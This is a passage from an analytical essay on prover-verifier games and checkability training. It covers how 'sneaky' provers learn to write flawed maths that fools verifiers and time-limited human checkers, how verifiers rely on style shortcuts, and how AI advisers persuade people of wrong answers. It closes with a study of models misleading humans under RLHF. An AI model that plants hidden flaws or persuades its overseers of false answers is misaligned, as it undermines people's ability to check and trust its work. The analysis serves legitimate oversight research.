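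By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that rewards from a language model judge gave lower average accuracy than rewards from a rule-based checker for all four models they trained, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. They also tried sending the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. This can reduce false rejections and cannot add any, but it can let wrong answers through. Average accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models. When Cai and colleagues used the second opinions to estimate the false rejection rate and adjusted the training updates for it, average accuracy rose above the rule-based result for all four.

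Verifiers of computer programs do not all err in the same direction either. El Mansouri and colleagues tested RM-Mistral-7B on problems from APPS, the collection that Hammond and Adam-Day used, and also made wrong programs by adding bugs to correct ones. RM-Mistral-7B accepted more than half of the buggy programs, while GPT-4o-mini working alone tended to reject programs whether or not they were correct. Since the problems came from the same collection, the difference probably comes from the verifiers and how the researchers used them. GPT-4o-mini's instructions warned of subtle bugs, whereas RM-Mistral-7B only gave a score, and the researchers chose the threshold for acceptance.

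A verifier's tendency to accept or reject solutions can also change with the prover. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the share of wrong solutions that the same verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. In checkability training, the prover and the verifier both change every round, so error rates measured in one round may not hold in the next.

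## Do verifiers check the solution or recognise its author?

A verifier can have low error rates without checking any maths. The helpful prover is mostly right and the sneaky prover mostly wrong, so if they write in different styles, the verifier can use style alone to predict fairly well whether an answer is correct. Low error rates would then be evidence about the provers' styles rather than about soundness or completeness.

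### Low error rates without checking

Suppose each prover writes 100 solutions, of which the helpful prover gets 90 right and the sneaky prover gets 5 right. The helpful prover always opens with "First, we find" and the sneaky prover never does. A verifier that accepts every solution with this opening, and no others, rejects 5 of the 95 correct solutions (about 5%) and accepts 10 of the 105 wrong ones (about 10%). If the sneaky prover then learns to open with the same words, the verifier accepts all 200 solutions, so its false acceptance rate rises to 100% and its false rejection rate falls to zero.

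The comparison loss rewards the verifier for scoring right solutions above wrong ones, which it can often do from style alone. Pairing every right solution in the example with every wrong one gives 9,975 pairs. In 86% of them, the right solution is the helpful prover's and the wrong one is the sneaky prover's, so style ranks them correctly. In 14%, both solutions have the same style, and the verifier must use some other difference. Style ranks the wrong solution higher in 0.5%.

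Neural networks are known to take such shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, so the problem could not be detected from its training accuracy.

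### Telling the two provers apart

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether their provers differed in ways that are easy to learn. They trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to predict whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. They trained a separate one for every 400 steps of prover training, each on a small set with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions.

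The area under the ROC curve measured the discriminator's success. It is the probability that the discriminator ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the signed relative reward, the value was close to 1 at the end of the first round and close to 0.5 throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, which gives the prover the verifier's score only when the answer suits the prover's role, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

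Such a small model could hardly have checked the maths, so it probably relied on surface features, some of which may have been crude mistakes. In one sneaky solution from round 0, nearly every sentence starts with "So" or "And", and the arithmetic includes 45 + 90 = 110 and 150 − 110 = 33. A sneaky solution from round 3 reads smoothly, and its only error is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which makes the final answer four gallons of paint instead of three.

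The game may have removed the difference in style between the helpful and sneaky provers. A verifier that scores the helpful prover's style highly also rewards the sneaky prover for copying it, and the copies then enter the next verifier's training data labelled "wrong".

The result for the last round is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The verifier is larger than the discriminator and trains on more data, so it might find a difference that the discriminator missed. The sneaky prover also took longer in later rounds to become mostly wrong, so for part of the last round it may have been hard to tell from the helpful prover because it was still writing many correct solutions. And the verifier's data includes an equal share from every earlier round, so it always contains the easily separated solutions from the first round.

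### Why the correctness-gated reward may have worked less well

Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, while its scores rose more slowly than under the signed relative reward. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the two roles soon developed distinct styles, and that the next verifier learned to recognise those styles instead of correctness. They also suspect that solutions written after the provers have fully separated do not make a verifier more robust.

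This could explain why the verifier was easier to fool in round 3 than in round 1. The prover restarts from its original weights each round, so in its sneaky role it can settle into a style that earlier provers didn't use. A verifier that relied on recognising the old styles would not recognise the new one. The discriminator trains on the current round's solutions and the verifier only on those from earlier rounds, so the discriminator can easily tell the provers apart in the same round that the verifier is fooled.

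The explanation is plausible but untested. Kirchner and colleagues reused a data mixture they had tuned for the signed relative reward, and they acknowledge that poor settings or too few rounds could also explain the result. A direct test would be to rewrite both provers' solutions in one style, train a verifier on the rewritten versions, and see whether it becomes harder to fool.

### Safeguards and their gaps

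Kirchner and colleagues give the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each round. This doesn't separate correctness from role, because one model plays both roles and its right solutions can come mostly from the helpful role. The 200 solutions in the example are already almost balanced, with 95 right and 105 wrong. Kirchner and colleagues note that correctness in their data correlates strongly with which prover wrote the solution.

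Balancing right and wrong solutions within each role would remove the shortcut, because a verifier that went by style would then reject half of the right solutions and accept half of the wrong ones. But a sneaky prover that is right 5% of the time has to write about 2,000 solutions to produce 100 right ones. Some of those 100 will contain a planted flaw that happened not to change the answer, and a careful verifier would have good reason to reject them.

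Dropping the roles doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only on the verifier's score, its correct solutions came mostly from early in training and the incorrect ones from later, so the two could still differ in style.

Kim and Lee's game unintentionally weakens the link between style and correctness. Their faithful translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the solver is right only 57% of the time. If their sneaky translator were wrong as often as the sneaky prover in the example, a verifier that judged by style would accept 43 of every 138 wrong solutions, or 31%. This protection would weaken as the solver improved. Kim and Lee did not test whether a model could tell their translators apart.

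Attacks on a frozen verifier test for the shortcut more directly, especially when the attacker shares no weights with the helpful prover and can change its style. If the verifier relies on a style that is easy to copy, such an attacker should succeed quickly. Later verifiers mostly took longer to fool, so they probably relied on something else, or at least on a style that was harder to find. But Kirchner and colleagues' attackers all came from the same family of models and learned only from rewards, so they could all have missed the same style. Anil and colleagues could also adjust the numbers in a message directly, which is harder with text because words can't change by small amounts. Kirchner and colleagues did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings, though they say a more complete evaluation would include them.

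The balanced best-of-*n* test is perhaps better evidence against the shortcut of recognising the prover. All its solutions come from the helpful prover, and half are right, so a verifier that recognised only the prover's role would pick a right one half the time. The share of right picks rose over the rounds, so the later verifiers must have responded to some difference between right and wrong solutions by the same prover.

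That difference might still have been superficial. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that weak models' wrong solutions more often contain surface-level errors, such as statements that contradict each other. Strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. This probably helps explain why the verifiers in the study caught far fewer of the strong models' wrong solutions. A verifier that relies on surface-level errors will do worse once a prover learns to avoid them.

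### Style and authorship in other AI judges

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show how a preference for longer solutions can be mistaken for an ability to check grade-school maths. For each problem, they took a right solution and a wrong one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had a language model lengthen the right solution to an average of 477 words. The oldest of the five reward models they tested did no better than chance at choosing between the two shorter solutions, but it usually preferred the long right solution to the wrong one. If tested only on the long solutions, it would have seemed able to check maths. Several newer reward models instead penalised long solutions.

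Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer particular authors. For each of 4,800 chatbot answers, they measured how much more likely the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, as a sign of that model's style. The correlation between this measure and the reward was about 0.1 on average, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some language models. This is limited evidence of bias, because some styles may go with better answers. But a verifier in a prover–verifier game has a stronger incentive to learn style, because the prover's two roles tie style closely to correctness.

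*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using 37 language models. Verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from their own family. In a smaller experiment with 12 of the models, verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose writing resembled their own. Similar models may make similar mistakes, so a verifier could be accepting these solutions because it would have made the same error, not because it recognised the author. Either explanation matters for Kirchner and colleagues' game, because its provers and verifiers all come from the GPT-4 family.

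### Four error rates instead of two

Researchers could expose the shortcut by reporting error rates separately for right and wrong solutions from each prover. This needs no extra labels because they assign the provers' roles themselves. The table compares the verifier from the example with another invented verifier that checks the maths and makes the same total number of errors of each kind.

| Solutions | Type of error | Errors when going by style | Errors when checking the maths |
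|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right (90) | false rejection | 0 (0%) | 5 (6%) |
| Sneaky, right (5) | false rejection | 5 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Helpful, wrong (10) | false acceptance | 10 (100%) | 1 (10%) |
| Sneaky, wrong (95) | false acceptance | 0 (0%) | 9 (9%) |
| All right (95) | false rejection | 5 (5%) | 5 (5%) |
| All wrong (105) | false acceptance | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

Only the first four rows distinguish the verifiers. The verifier that goes by style accepts every wrong solution from the helpful prover and rejects every correct solution from the sneaky one. The four rates can also show that a verifier catches ordinary mistakes but misses planted flaws, as it would if it accepted 10% of the helpful prover's wrong solutions and 60% of the sneaky prover's.

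Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. On all 200 solutions, the verifier that judges by style has a gain of 42.5 percentage points, because 90% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 47.5% of all solutions. On the helpful prover's solutions alone, its gain is zero because it accepts all of them.

If a verifier gives scores, calculating the four rates requires a single acceptance threshold for both provers. Researchers who don't want to choose a threshold could instead measure how often a correct solution outscores an incorrect one by the same prover, counting ties as half. The verifier that judges by style would get 93% if both provers' solutions were pooled, but 50% for each prover separately.

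The rare groups need enough solutions to give reliable rates. A verifier that rejects 45% of the sneaky prover's right solutions has a 5% chance of accepting all five in the example. The smallest group in Sagawa and colleagues' bird data had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. They trained another classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group it handled worst, and stopped training early so that it wouldn't memorise the images. Its accuracy on the worst group was 86.0%, up from 60.0%, while its average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.2%. A verifier could be trained in the same way.

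Separate rates for each prover won't reveal a shortcut that works within a single role, such as a preference for long solutions. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models described in *AdaJudge* (2026), tests for such shortcuts by pairing each prompt with three good answers and three bad ones, in concise, detailed and formatted versions. The hard cases compare a good answer in a simple style with a bad one in a more elaborate style. In a prover–verifier game, researchers could rewrite sneaky solutions in the helpful prover's style without changing the maths, and see whether the verifier's verdicts change.

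A verifier that explains its verdicts can also be right for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compared the reasons that AI judges give with reference explanations. It found that even strong models such as GPT-5 sometimes give faulty reasons for correct verdicts, though more capable models do so less often. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier returns only a score, so it can't be checked this way.

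## Did time-limited human checkers show the same pattern?

Time-limited human checkers showed the same pattern as verifiers on the helpful prover's solutions but not on the sneaky prover's. In later rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' training, people judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and verifiers also got better at ranking them. On sneaky solutions, people did worse over the rounds, while verifiers became harder to fool. The two human results come from separate studies, and the one on sneaky solutions was a small pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Neither study reports how often people accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones.

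### The main study

In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions to grade-school maths problems that the models had not trained on. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the starting model, and the prover trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The contractors had 45 seconds to read each solution and click "True" or "False". They made 15,983 judgements, or a little over 200 each.

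Kirchner and colleagues took at most one right and one wrong solution to each problem from each prover, and gave every contractor an equal number of right and wrong solutions. They assigned solutions at random, so practice and tiredness should have affected all rounds about equally. No contractor worked more than four hours in total. The contractors' pay didn't depend on their accuracy, and they never learned which of their judgements were correct.

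Contractors were told to judge the whole solution, forgive clumsy language, and guess if time ran out. They could not use paper or a calculator. The example task is to find the total weight of a container and five animals. The solution is correct, although it says that a pink frog "is a green toad" where it should say that they weigh the same, and it ends with a long chain of sums. Without the sums, the problem and solution are about 240 words long, so a contractor would have to read about 320 words a minute to finish them once in 45 seconds, with no time left for checking. The time pressure was deliberate, and the instructions warned contractors that they might not be able to read everything.

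A time limit probably makes people worse at telling correct from incorrect, without making them more lenient or strict. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports this result for news headlines, with accuracy falling from 72.7% to 69.6% under time pressure. The effect may be different for maths solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues had no group without a time limit for comparison.

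All of the wrong solutions were unintentional model errors, so the study doesn't test whether people catch planted flaws. The researchers also removed four contractors who did no better than chance. On a balanced set, a checker who accepts everything or rejects everything is right half the time. The rule would therefore exclude the checkers most prone to each kind of error, the most lenient and the strictest, along with those who were guessing. With only four exclusions, though, this can't have changed the results much.

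They also left out problems for which they had only right or only wrong solutions. These made up about a third of the problems in each round, even with 128 attempts at each. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that the prover always or never solves.

### What the contractors got right

The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. Accuracy dropped most on questions that the prover could not reliably solve, where users most need a check.

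With the helpful prover, contractors became more accurate over the rounds and took less time to reach a correct verdict, so the gain in accuracy didn't come simply from reading more slowly. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, even though the prover solved many more problems.

If the checkers' accuracy rose over the rounds and finished level with the starting model, it must have been lower in the early rounds. Checkability training therefore seems to have restored the legibility lost early in training, without raising it above its starting level. That is still much better than training for correctness alone, which made solutions steadily harder to judge.

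Some of the change may come from how the researchers defined an error. They asked contractors whether the whole solution was valid, but presumably scored the verdicts by the final answer, as they did elsewhere. A contractor who rejected a right answer because the reasoning made no sense would then have been marked wrong despite following the instructions. This probably happened often with the correctness-only prover's late solutions, which were largely unintelligible, and rarely with the helpful prover's coherent ones.

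### Two very different checkers can both score 80%

Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of recall and specificity, so people with 80% accuracy could be accepting 95% of right solutions and rejecting 65% of wrong ones, or accepting 65% and rejecting 95%. The first group would accept 35% of wrong solutions, seven times as many as the second group's 5%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions of this kind, describes a checker with two numbers. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence the checker wants before accepting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who receive advice from an AI system, counting acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. Here, the hit rate *H* is recall, and the false alarm rate *FA*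 is the false acceptance rate. With the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, the two numbers are

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*) and criterion *c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*FA*)).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive criterion means the checker is strict, and a negative one means it is lenient. The table applies the formulas to the two groups and to a third group with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion.

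| Checker | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy on a balanced set | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 65% | 95% | 80% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Neutral | 84% | 84% | 84% | 2.03 | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 65% | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 |

All three are equally good at telling right from wrong. They differ only in how readily they accept.

Leniency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contractors' improvement on helpful solutions. If they had just accepted more solutions without checking them, their accuracy would have fallen. For example, if the strict checker accepts a random fifth of the solutions they would otherwise reject, recall rises from 65% to 72%, but specificity falls from 95% to 76% and accuracy to 74%. A neutral checker who becomes more lenient also loses accuracy. Leniency helps only a checker who starts out too strict and then accepts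 the most plausible of the doubtful solutions, as in the step from 80% to 84% in the table.

That exception matters because the same step would lower the checker's accuracy on a set of wrong solutions from 95% to 84%. A shift from strict to neutral could therefore produce both of Kirchner and colleagues' main results, raising accuracy on the helpful prover's balanced solutions and lowering it on the sneaky prover's, without changing people's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. I doubt this explains the results, because the contractors also became faster on helpful solutions and the two studies used different designs, but only the separate error rates could rule it out.

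The doubling of errors on correctness-only solutions is just as hard to divide into false acceptances and false rejections. People who can't follow a solution may reject it even when the answer is right, or they may give up and accept it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give some reason to suspect false acceptances. They measured how well an explanation helps a rater judge an answer, mostly using language models as raters. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the explanation. Their score is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate but scores only 50%.

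More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues followed the model Tulu 3.1 through preference optimisation, a stage of training that uses comparisons between answers. Before this stage, explanations led raters to reject 72% of the wrong answers to grade-school problems that they had accepted without an explanation. Afterwards, the figure was only 60%. The researchers suggest that the training made wrong answers read more fluently. The correctness-only prover's solutions instead became unreadable, so the extra errors in checking them could well have been false rejections.

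Their results also make it less likely that tidy presentation alone explains the contractors' improvement on helpful solutions. Rewriting grade-school solutions as numbered steps lowered the score for all three models they tested, and simplifying the language lowered it further. Comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed did help. People may respond to layout differently from language models, but the helpful prover's later solutions probably had advantages beyond neat steps.

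### The pilot with sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues ran the pilot before the main study. Its 10 contractors had one minute per solution instead of 45 seconds. They judged solutions from the sneaky prover and from provers trained on the verifier's score alone. They saw the rounds in order from round 0 over a month.

The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions started comparatively high and fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues don't report the mix of right and wrong solutions, but the sneaky prover is nearly always wrong by the end of a round, so accuracy on its solutions is close to the share of wrong solutions that people rejected. The pilot is therefore the closest the paper comes to measuring human soundness, though it is the weaker of the two studies.

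The abstract and introduction both say that human accuracy decreases on the sneaky prover's solutions, and neither mentions the pilot's problems. The warning about those problems appears beside the graph and in an appendix. OpenAI's summary also omits it, and says that the sneaky solutions "initially confuse human evaluators". That wording gets the order wrong, or is at least misleading, because people did best on the earliest sneaky solutions.

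Kirchner and colleagues found independent evidence that the flaws became harder to spot. They had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The later solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

This matters for a reader who has no time to check everything. Suppose a reader checks three steps, chosen at random, of a six-step solution. If three of the six steps are flawed, the reader has a 5% chance of missing all the flaws. If only one is flawed, the chance of missing it is 50%, even if that flaw is no subtler than the three in the first case.

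The published samples mostly fit this trend. In one from early in round 1, the problem is to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% have been sold. The wrong solution discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives and fate, and never reaches the answer, 48. But a wrong solution from late in round 3 is also crude. The problem is to find how many trees someone must cut down to burn five logs a day from November to the end of February, if each tree yields 75 logs. The solution counts 11 days in November, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, which it rounds up to 17 trees. The correct answer is 8. The verifier gave this solution a high score, but most people would surely reject it within a minute.

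The same 10 contractors judged solutions from three rounds of training on the verifier's score alone. Their accuracy did not change significantly, although the verifiers had become somewhat harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues conclude they lack evidence that this kind of training makes solutions more legible to people. With so few contractors, the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

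The human ratings of provers trained against a verifier of their own size also came from the pilot, so the finding that people struggled with those provers' solutions has the same weaknesses.

### Subtler flaws, leniency or fatigue

More localised flaws are the most natural explanation for the fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions, but changes in the contractors could also have contributed. The pilot showed everyone the rounds in the same order, so the contractors judged the latest solutions after weeks of similar work, and the two effects can't be separated.

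*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this kind of decline to Mackworth's laboratory studies from 1948, in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they kept watch. Since the early 1960s, researchers have recognised that a watcher may miss more targets either because their sensitivity has fallen or because they want more evidence before reporting anything.

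People checking solutions are looking for flaws. A tired checker who wants more evidence before reporting a flaw accepts more solutions, so what psychologists call a conservative shift makes the checker more lenient. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on vigilance, describes an argument that much of the decline in detection over time comes from such shifts, driven by motivation and effort. If that held for the pilot, contractors might have been able to recognise flaws as well as before, but have become less inclined to search for them or to call a solution wrong.

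Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone can't distinguish the two causes, and that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure each cause separately. The pilot has a similar gap, because a false alarm would be the rejection of a correct solution and the sneaky prover wrote few correct solutions.

Research on misinformation shows that a one-sided test can mislead. Bad News is an online game meant to teach people to recognise fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made people more inclined to call news fake without making them better at telling fake news from true. If tested only on fake headlines, the players would have seemed to improve. Similarly, if nearly every solution was wrong, contractors who became more lenient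 would seem to get worse.

Fatigue doesn't explain everything. The contractors in the pilot also saw the solutions from training on the verifier's score in round order, and their accuracy on those did not fall significantly. If a month of work had made them much less careful, their accuracy should have fallen there too. This is only a weak control, because there were few contractors and those solutions might have become easier to judge, which could have hidden any effect of fatigue. The laboratory studies also tested people watching continuously for brief signals, so they are less relevant to work spread over a month.

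Practice would have had the opposite effect from fatigue. Someone who has judged sneaky solutions for weeks might learn where the flaws tend to be, and that most of the solutions are wrong. If practice helped more than fatigue hurt, the later solutions were even harder to judge than the results suggest. Kirchner and colleagues mention both possibilities. They fixed the problem in the main study by assigning solutions at random, but that study did not include sneaky solutions.

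### Why verifiers improved and people did not

Taking the results at face value, the trends compare as follows.

| Solutions | Verifiers in later rounds | People in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover's | picked right solutions more often from balanced sets | judged them more accurately and faster |
| Sneaky prover's | mostly took longer to fool | judged them less accurately |

The top row compares fairly similar measures, since both use balanced sets of the helpful prover's solutions. The bottom row compares different measures: how much training the sneaky prover needed to fool verifiers, and how people judged the solutions that training produced. In the early rounds, the finished sneaky solutions also fooled the current verifier, because training stopped once they did.

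The most likely reason for the difference is that the verifiers were retrained and the people were not. Retraining on labelled sneaky solutions taught each new verifier to catch many of the crude flaws, so the sneaky prover had to find others. People could spot the crude flaws without training. As those flaws disappeared, people were left with solutions that were harder for them to judge, and they had no labelled examples to learn from. The retraining that protected the verifiers may therefore have made the sneaky prover better at fooling people.

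Kirchner and colleagues instead write that sneaky solutions that are harder for smaller verifiers to detect are also harder for people to detect, and they take this as a sign that legibility transfers from small models to humans. The two accounts are compatible if "harder to detect" refers to a fixed verifier. But the researchers did not report how one fixed verifier scored the sneaky solutions from every round, so this reading remains a guess.

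The round 0 verifier would suit that test because, like the contractors, it had never trained on sneaky solutions. If it also did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds, the contractors' results would resemble those of a verifier that had not been retrained. The reverse test would let contractors practise on flaws from earlier rounds, with the answers, before judging new ones. If their accuracy then held steady, the fall in the pilot would more likely reflect a lack of training than a limit on what people can check.

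Both tests would need to present right and wrong solutions from the sneaky prover in random order and report the two error rates separately. Kim and Lee, who followed up the original study most directly, ran no human experiments and left them to future work. Zhang and colleagues derive theoretical limits on both errors for a person questioning a language model, but their limit on false rejections depends on how reliably people carry out each check. They say nobody has yet measured this reliability for human reviewers.

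## Which error do persuasive answers cause in other human studies?

In most other human studies, people accepted persuasive wrong answers much more often than they rejected right ones. This difference disappeared, and may have reversed, when the adviser was a poor liar. Feedback also made people less willing to follow an adviser that kept being wrong. Several of these studies reported errors separately for true and false argued answers, which Kirchner and colleagues' human studies don't do.

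### One adviser, right half the time

In the simplest design, a person chooses between two answers to a question, and one adviser argues for an answer picked at random. The person makes a false acceptance by choosing the adviser's answer when it is wrong, and a false rejection by choosing the other answer when the adviser is right.

In this design, people who ignore the adviser and get 60% of questions right will reject 40% of the right answers it defends and accept 40% of the wrong ones. The two error rates are equal for such people whatever their accuracy, so a large gap between the rates must come from the adviser.

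In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment as an online quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. They knew their partner might not be helpful. They followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% when it argued for the wrong one. They followed human persuaders 85% and 35% of the time, respectively.

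People rejected 11% of Claude's right answers but accepted 46% of its wrong ones. Signal detection formulas suggest that they could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with Claude as with a human persuader (a sensitivity of 1.3 and 1.4, respectively), but were more willing to accept Claude's answers (a criterion of −0.55, compared with −0.33). These estimates are rough because they come from averages over many people. Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while that of human persuaders did not.

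In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded what 68 judges thought of claims about COVID-19 before an AI adviser spoke. The judges took about 11 minutes to assess each claim. The adviser, GPT-4o, argued for or against the claim, answered the judge's questions, and was right about half the time. The results below pool groups that the paper lists separately.

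| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with it beforehand | 62% | 39% |
| Judge agreed with it afterwards | 84% | 63% |

The adviser persuaded slightly more judges when it was wrong than when it was right. In signal detection terms, the judges' sensitivity hardly changed (from 0.58 to 0.67), but their criterion moved from almost exactly neutral to −0.66. The adviser made them more willing to accept claims without making them much better at telling true claims from false ones.

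Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The mainstream judges accepted 71% of the adviser's wrong answers and the sceptics accepted 53%, but the two groups rejected right answers at similar rates (14% and 18%).

In other sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of the claim. Judges were right in 70% of these sessions, compared with 60% of sessions with one adviser. Errors in a debate can't be split in the same way, because a judge who picks the wrong side both accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one.

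Both studies told their models to defend an assigned answer but did not train them to deceive. A sneaky prover learns from thousands of attempts which wrong solutions the verifier accepts. People may well do worse against a model trained that way.

### Skilled and unskilled liars

Rahman and colleagues took the single-adviser design, called consultancy, from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In that study, judges answered questions about short stories they were not allowed to read. The consultant could quote from the story to support its assigned answer. Judges had no time limit, but they lost points for every extra round of questions. They learned the right answer after each session, so they could adjust to the consultants' tricks.

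In some sessions the consultant was a person, usually an experienced competitive debater, and in others it was GPT-4. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4, the judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with a more persuasive consultant. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most convincing. Like a prover's training, this selection favours arguments that a weaker judge finds persuasive. The judges received no feedback after their initial training. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, compared with 12% of debates.

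The table collects the error rates from all of these single-adviser conditions.

| Study | Adviser | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues | paid people | 35% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues | people, mostly debaters | 40% | about 12% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 13% | 26% |
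| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | at least about 33% | at most about 11% |

The approximate figures assume that consultants were honest in half of the sessions. With human consultants, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was lying, which implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. In Khan and colleagues' study, 74% of the mistaken consultancies came from the judge failing to get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant. Those mistakes were all false acceptances, which gives the limits in the bottom row.

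GPT-4 in 2023 is the only exception. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant who lies badly gives itself away, while an honest consultant can't prove its honesty as decisively, so some doubt always remains. Feedback alone can't explain the reversal, because the judges of human consultants also received feedback. But there were only 76 sessions with GPT-4, and a 13-point difference between two groups of about 38 could easily be due to chance.

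Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that the adviser's skill matters. The gap in accuracy between honest and dishonest sessions was smaller when they tested two weaker models as consultants. With a language model as the judge, choosing each argument from more candidate versions helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that chatbots already argue well for right answers and so have more room to improve at defending wrong ones. If so, the exception is unlikely to last. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was deceiving quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did.

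The most common mistake in both story studies was failing to draw out evidence that a dishonest consultant was hiding. In a prover–verifier game, by contrast, the checker has the whole maths problem and can in principle find any flaw in the solution by working through it. The consultancy results may therefore overstate how often people would accept wrong maths solutions.

### What feedback teaches people

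In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The study also varied feedback, with participants in only some conditions learning the correct answer after each conversation.

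With feedback, models with a helpful record persuaded people 67% of the time, and models with an unhelpful record 21%. Without feedback, the models with an unhelpful record did at least as well, at 48% compared with 38%. These figures are not false acceptance rates, because a model with a helpful record could argue for a wrong answer in the last conversation, and a model with an unhelpful record could argue for a right one.

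Jones and colleagues also found limited evidence that arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones. The difference appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answer. If both kinds of argument were always equally persuasive, the false acceptance and false rejection rates would add up to 100%, as they do for a verifier that accepts at random.

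People seem to have learned from feedback how far to trust the adviser rather than how to check its arguments. A good record did not help models that could hold a conversation significantly more than it helped models that only stated an answer. Models that had been right four times in a row could then persuade people of false answers. A verifier that recognises a solution's author instead of checking the maths has the same weakness.

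Kirchner and colleagues' contractors judged isolated solutions without feedback or any sign of which prover had written them, so they could not have learned which prover to trust. Feedback in that setting could have helped only by teaching them to recognize flaws, and Jones and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this after a handful of examples.

### A model trained for approval

None of the advisers discussed so far had been trained to persuade its judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a model trained to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then trains a language model to score well on it. Nobody told the model to deceive. It had no separate helpful and sneaky roles, and its reward did not change in response to what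 it learned.

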